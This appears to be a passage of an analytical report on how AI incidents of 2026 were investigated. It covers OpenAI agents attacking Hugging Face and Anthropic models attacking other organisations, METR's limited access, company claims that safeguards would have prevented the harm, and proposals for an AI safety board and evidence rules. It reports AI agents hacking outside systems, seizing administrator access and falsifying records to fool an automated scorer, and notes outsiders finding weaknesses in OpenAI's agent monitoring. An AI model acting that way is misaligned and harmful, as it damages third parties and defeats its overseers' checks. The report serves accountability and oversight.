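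However, early claims can do damage before anyone corrects them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress. Calvin says that the letter called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and that Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Lawmakers who accepted the first explanation could have concluded that they needed to regulate test environments but not how companies train models.

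Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. That is a fair excuse for an incomplete account of events, since victims and other companies need the basic facts at once. It is a weaker excuse for the claim about what the safeguards would have blocked, because nobody needed that claim in the first week and leaving it out would not have delayed the announcement.

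A company that wants to include such a claim can say how little it has tested. OpenAI did this in part. It described its results for the Codex set-up and automated review as "preliminary experiments", but said in the heading above them that its guardrails "would have detected" the incident. Anthropic could have written in July: "We expect that the hacking classifiers on our released models would have blocked this behaviour. We have not yet tested this, and we do not use those classifiers in evaluations of this kind."

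## Who should investigate, with what access, and what must be published

A company gains little by adding caveats to the foreseeability and prevention claims in its own postmortem. If readers accept that nobody could have foreseen the incident, the company takes less of the blame and is harder to sue for negligence. If they accept that the safeguards on its products would have stopped the agents, customers have less reason to leave. The employees who write the postmortem may be honest, but they are judging decisions made by their own managers and colleagues.

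Critics have the opposite interest. LASST's lawsuit depends on showing that people at OpenAI knew of the danger or chose not to know. A rival company benefits if customers blame an incident on one developer's carelessness rather than on a problem that all capable models share. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", and Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verifiers. Investigators have interests too. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments, partly for investigating AI incidents.

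Having a stake in a claim doesn't make it false, but claims that hurt the claimant deserve more trust. Anthropic made such an admission when it withdrew its July explanation, which put most of the blame on a misconfigured test environment. The admission was still of some use to Anthropic, which cited the incidents to support its existing view that AI developers should slow down together.

### Six days at OpenAI

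On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. It could describe the terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public.

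Six of the questions were about what the agents did and why, and resembled ones METR had proposed the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair, and the answer was yes, but it also draws attention to a test that other people designed. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI had investigated it, so the investigators did not assess OpenAI's prevention claims. METR mentions one of these claims in a footnote, saying that the hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

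The choice of dates also matters for foreseeability. OpenAI told METR that it started the period on June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day. The advice on-call staff gave on June 27 would be much harder to defend if they knew about the administrator access, but the seven questions did not cover what staff knew.

The investigators could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just attacked another company is prudent, but while it stays locked, nobody can resample it to find out whether a clearer instruction or a blocked action would have changed what it did.

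The investigators also had little time. Three people had six days to cover about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at twelve hours a day, that left about ten minutes per transcript. METR thinks a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI models to do most of the reading.

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI criticised the arrangement in the *Guardian*, saying that the only people to examine the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent" (quoted in Common Dreams, *'Urgency Is Real'*). In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see. Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.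 OpenAI can answer such letters vaguely unless Congress issues a subpoena.

The investigators' own account is more favourable. They had planned one two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked for signs of the intrusion. By the end they also had 1,196 from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions at some length.

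METR also admits to a conflict of interest. It wanted to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and it writes that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Readers can probably trust the main findings, several of which were embarrassing for OpenAI, but should be more careful about the report's tone and emphasis. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation for the next case would face the same pressure.

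### What investigators need

METR's proposal of July 28, as The Decoder summarises it, asks for much more than OpenAI gave. Anthropic's September agreement for an investigation of its own four incidents comes closer:

| METR's proposal | Investigation at OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not stated |
| See complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7–13 | Wide access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
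| Interview staff | Nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope | Not stated |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |

For the deepest investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without particular parts of its training data, to find out what those parts contributed. Only the developer is likely to have the computing power and data for this.

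METR's agreement with Anthropic helped before METR had published anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so anyone can run a monitor on it.

METR does not appear to have published results from the Anthropic investigation. Its list of updates up to November 5 includes no report on that investigation, although the list also omits the OpenAI investigation. An eight-week period starting in early September would have ended in early November, so an extension is a plausible explanation.

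### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the information it withholds and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. They should hold no shares in the company.

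Evaluators who are already working inside the company when an incident begins could be very useful for judging foreseeability. They could write down what staff know and how risky a test seems before anyone knows the outcome. An investigator who arrives three weeks later has to reconstruct this from messages and memories.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and their assessment was much more thorough than the OpenAI investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, starting on August 12, or about 140 working days compared with 18 at OpenAI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence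 METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, yet it redacted nothing. That review was much lighter and probably contained few secrets. Readers can therefore learn little from a right to publish about how much evidence they will get. In an incident investigation, details of how the company trained the model are likely to be both the most secret evidence and the most useful for explaining the model's behaviour.

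Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to turn down the audit. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

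METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and most auditors lack that protection. But companies do give METR access and free use of their models, and the access is valuable because METR could not do this work without it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the ban on vetoes answers part of his complaint, but not his point about authority. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank, unlike an AI company, can't tell them to leave.

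Outsiders have already tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of the safeguards behind its prevention claims. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. These weaknesses don't show that the monitoring would have missed the July attack, but they are a good reason to want more than a description of the system before accepting that it would have caught the agents a day early.

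### The transportation safety board

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, can investigate without being invited. After a plane crash, the airline has to notify the board at once and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and relevant records. The board can subpoena documents and testimony, and it decides for itself which questions to ask.

The National Transportation Safety Board still relies on airlines and manufacturers, which usually join an investigation as "parties" and help collect facts because nobody else knows the equipment as well. The board excludes their lawyers and insurers and does the analysis itself. Parties may not release information from the investigation without its approval. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published details and blamed the driver.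 Tesla said it had already decided to withdraw.

At the end of an investigation, the board publishes its evidence and names a "probable cause" and contributing factors. In Tempe, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The phrase can lead people to think there was only one cause, but the board also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor procedures for assessing risk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of driverless testing. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them or fine anyone.

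Federal law also bars lawyers from using the board's report, including its conclusions about the cause, in a lawsuit for damages. They can still use its investigators' factual reports. Like a blameless postmortem, this rule gives pilots and engineers less reason to withhold information, because the board's conclusions can't be used to decide who pays damages. But victims have to hire their own experts to prove the cause again in court.

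### A safety board for AI

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for AI, with the power to compel documents and testimony and to examine the systems involved. It could work with outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, they would allow investigations only after clearly defined triggers, limit each one to the incident, keep certain information confidential and give one agency priority over the others. Such a body would not have needed OpenAI's agreement to ask whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

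AI incidents are much easier to miss than plane crashes. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies disclosed them. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. But at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked didn't notice. A safety board would need a strict reporting duty, or it would never hear about attacks that the victims missed.

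A board might also be too slow. The transportation board often takes one or two years to complete a major investigation, and by then an AI company will have replaced the model several times. But the board usually publishes a preliminary account of the facts within about a month, and METR likewise suggests a narrow first investigation followed by a longer one.

Another objection is that the government doesn't yet know how to do the work. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, makes this point about safety testing and argues that adequate tests don't exist yet. Under the bill, licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to the government at least twice a year. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, an attorney general could ask a court to block it.

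Continuous checks might prevent some incidents, but the verifiers that run them would be a poor choice to investigate the rest. A verifier that had approved a company's safeguards would have its own reason to call the failure unforeseeable. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s partly so that the board could criticise regulators.

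Giving more people access to secret models also creates a security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a government body with access to every major developer's models would be a much more attractive target.

Insurers could demand evidence without waiting for a new agency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. An insurer has a good reason to find out whether a safeguard works, because it will lose money if it charges too little for the next policy. But it may also want to find fault with the customer so it can refuse the current claim. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, also want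 governments to make companies disclose severe incidents. For other incidents, they propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

### What current rules require

The main reporting rules in Europe and the United States ask companies what happened, and some ask why:

| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
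| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine | 15 days, or less for deaths and the most widespread harm | The incident and the company's investigation and repairs |
| EU Code of Practice, which is voluntary | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm | The chain of events and a root-cause analysis, including safeguards that failed or that someone got around |
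| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Similar incidents | 72 hours | Similar information |

None of these rules requires a company to provide evidence when it claims that a safeguard would have prevented the harm. The Code of Practice comes closest, because it requires a company to explain which safeguards failed. But the company could do that and then claim, without any test, that its new monitor would have prevented the harm.

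SB 53 also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A baseless prevention claim could break this rule. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so the rule probably wouldn't cover most claims about incidents like those of 2026.

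It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did falsify some records, but apparently to fool an automated scorer, and whether that counts is debatable. California also keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, so outsiders could not use them to check a company's postmortem.

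The European rules protect evidence better. Under Article 73, a company must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years.

### What to preserve and publish

Publishing the evidence also lets readers judge the investigators, which, as Cotra points out, makes it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones. The following list would let others test most foreseeability and prevention claims:

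| What to preserve | What others could test with it | Main risk of sharing it | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs and transcripts, with the time of each action | Whether a monitor would have raised a flag before the harm | Exposing victims' data or methods of attack | At least one full transcript of each incident, without private data or usable attack methods |
| The models involved and snapshots of their environments | What the agents would have done after a block or a clearer instruction | Theft or another escape | Nothing, but investigators should be able to run them in a sealed environment |
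| The safeguards and their settings on the day | Whether an adequate safeguard already existed | Showing attackers where the gaps are | Detection and false-alarm rates for the old and new versions |
| Alerts, staff messages, approvals and risk estimates | Whether people in each role should have acted | Lawsuits, and public blame for junior staff | A dated timeline by role, with the reasons for each decision |
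| Prompts, numbers of runs and how staff chose them | How precise and relevant a test of a safeguard was | Revealing some trade secrets | Nearly everything |
| Unredacted copies and a list of redactions | Whether the conclusions depend on hidden evidence | Hinting at what the company removed | The list, with an outsider's statement of how much the redactions matter |

Companies should make these copies quickly and store them where agents cannot change them. METR studied a copy of the message board from July 20. By then, agents had gained permissions that might have let them edit the board. METR thinks they probably didn't, but it could not rule this out.

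Keeping everything for years would be bad for privacy, especially when transcripts contain customers' conversations. A company could keep all its internal test runs for a limited time, and keep only those connected with an alert or incident for longer. The limit should be long. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and the company found it in August, so under a six-month limit the company could already have deleted the evidence.

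Legal exposure is the hardest risk to reduce. A frank account of why staff continued a test could help someone who is suing the company. But courts can often order a company to hand over such records anyway, and may penalise it for destroying them once it expects a lawsuit. Congress could give an AI safety board's conclusions the same protection in damages suits that the transportation board's conclusions have. Until then, a company could show its staff's messages to an outside investigator, who would publish a judgement on whether the messages support the company's claim about foreseeability.

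The data behind a prevention claim are usually much less sensitive than staff messages. OpenAI could publish the number of runs and the original attack rate behind its 100-fold result without naming an employee or helping an attacker.
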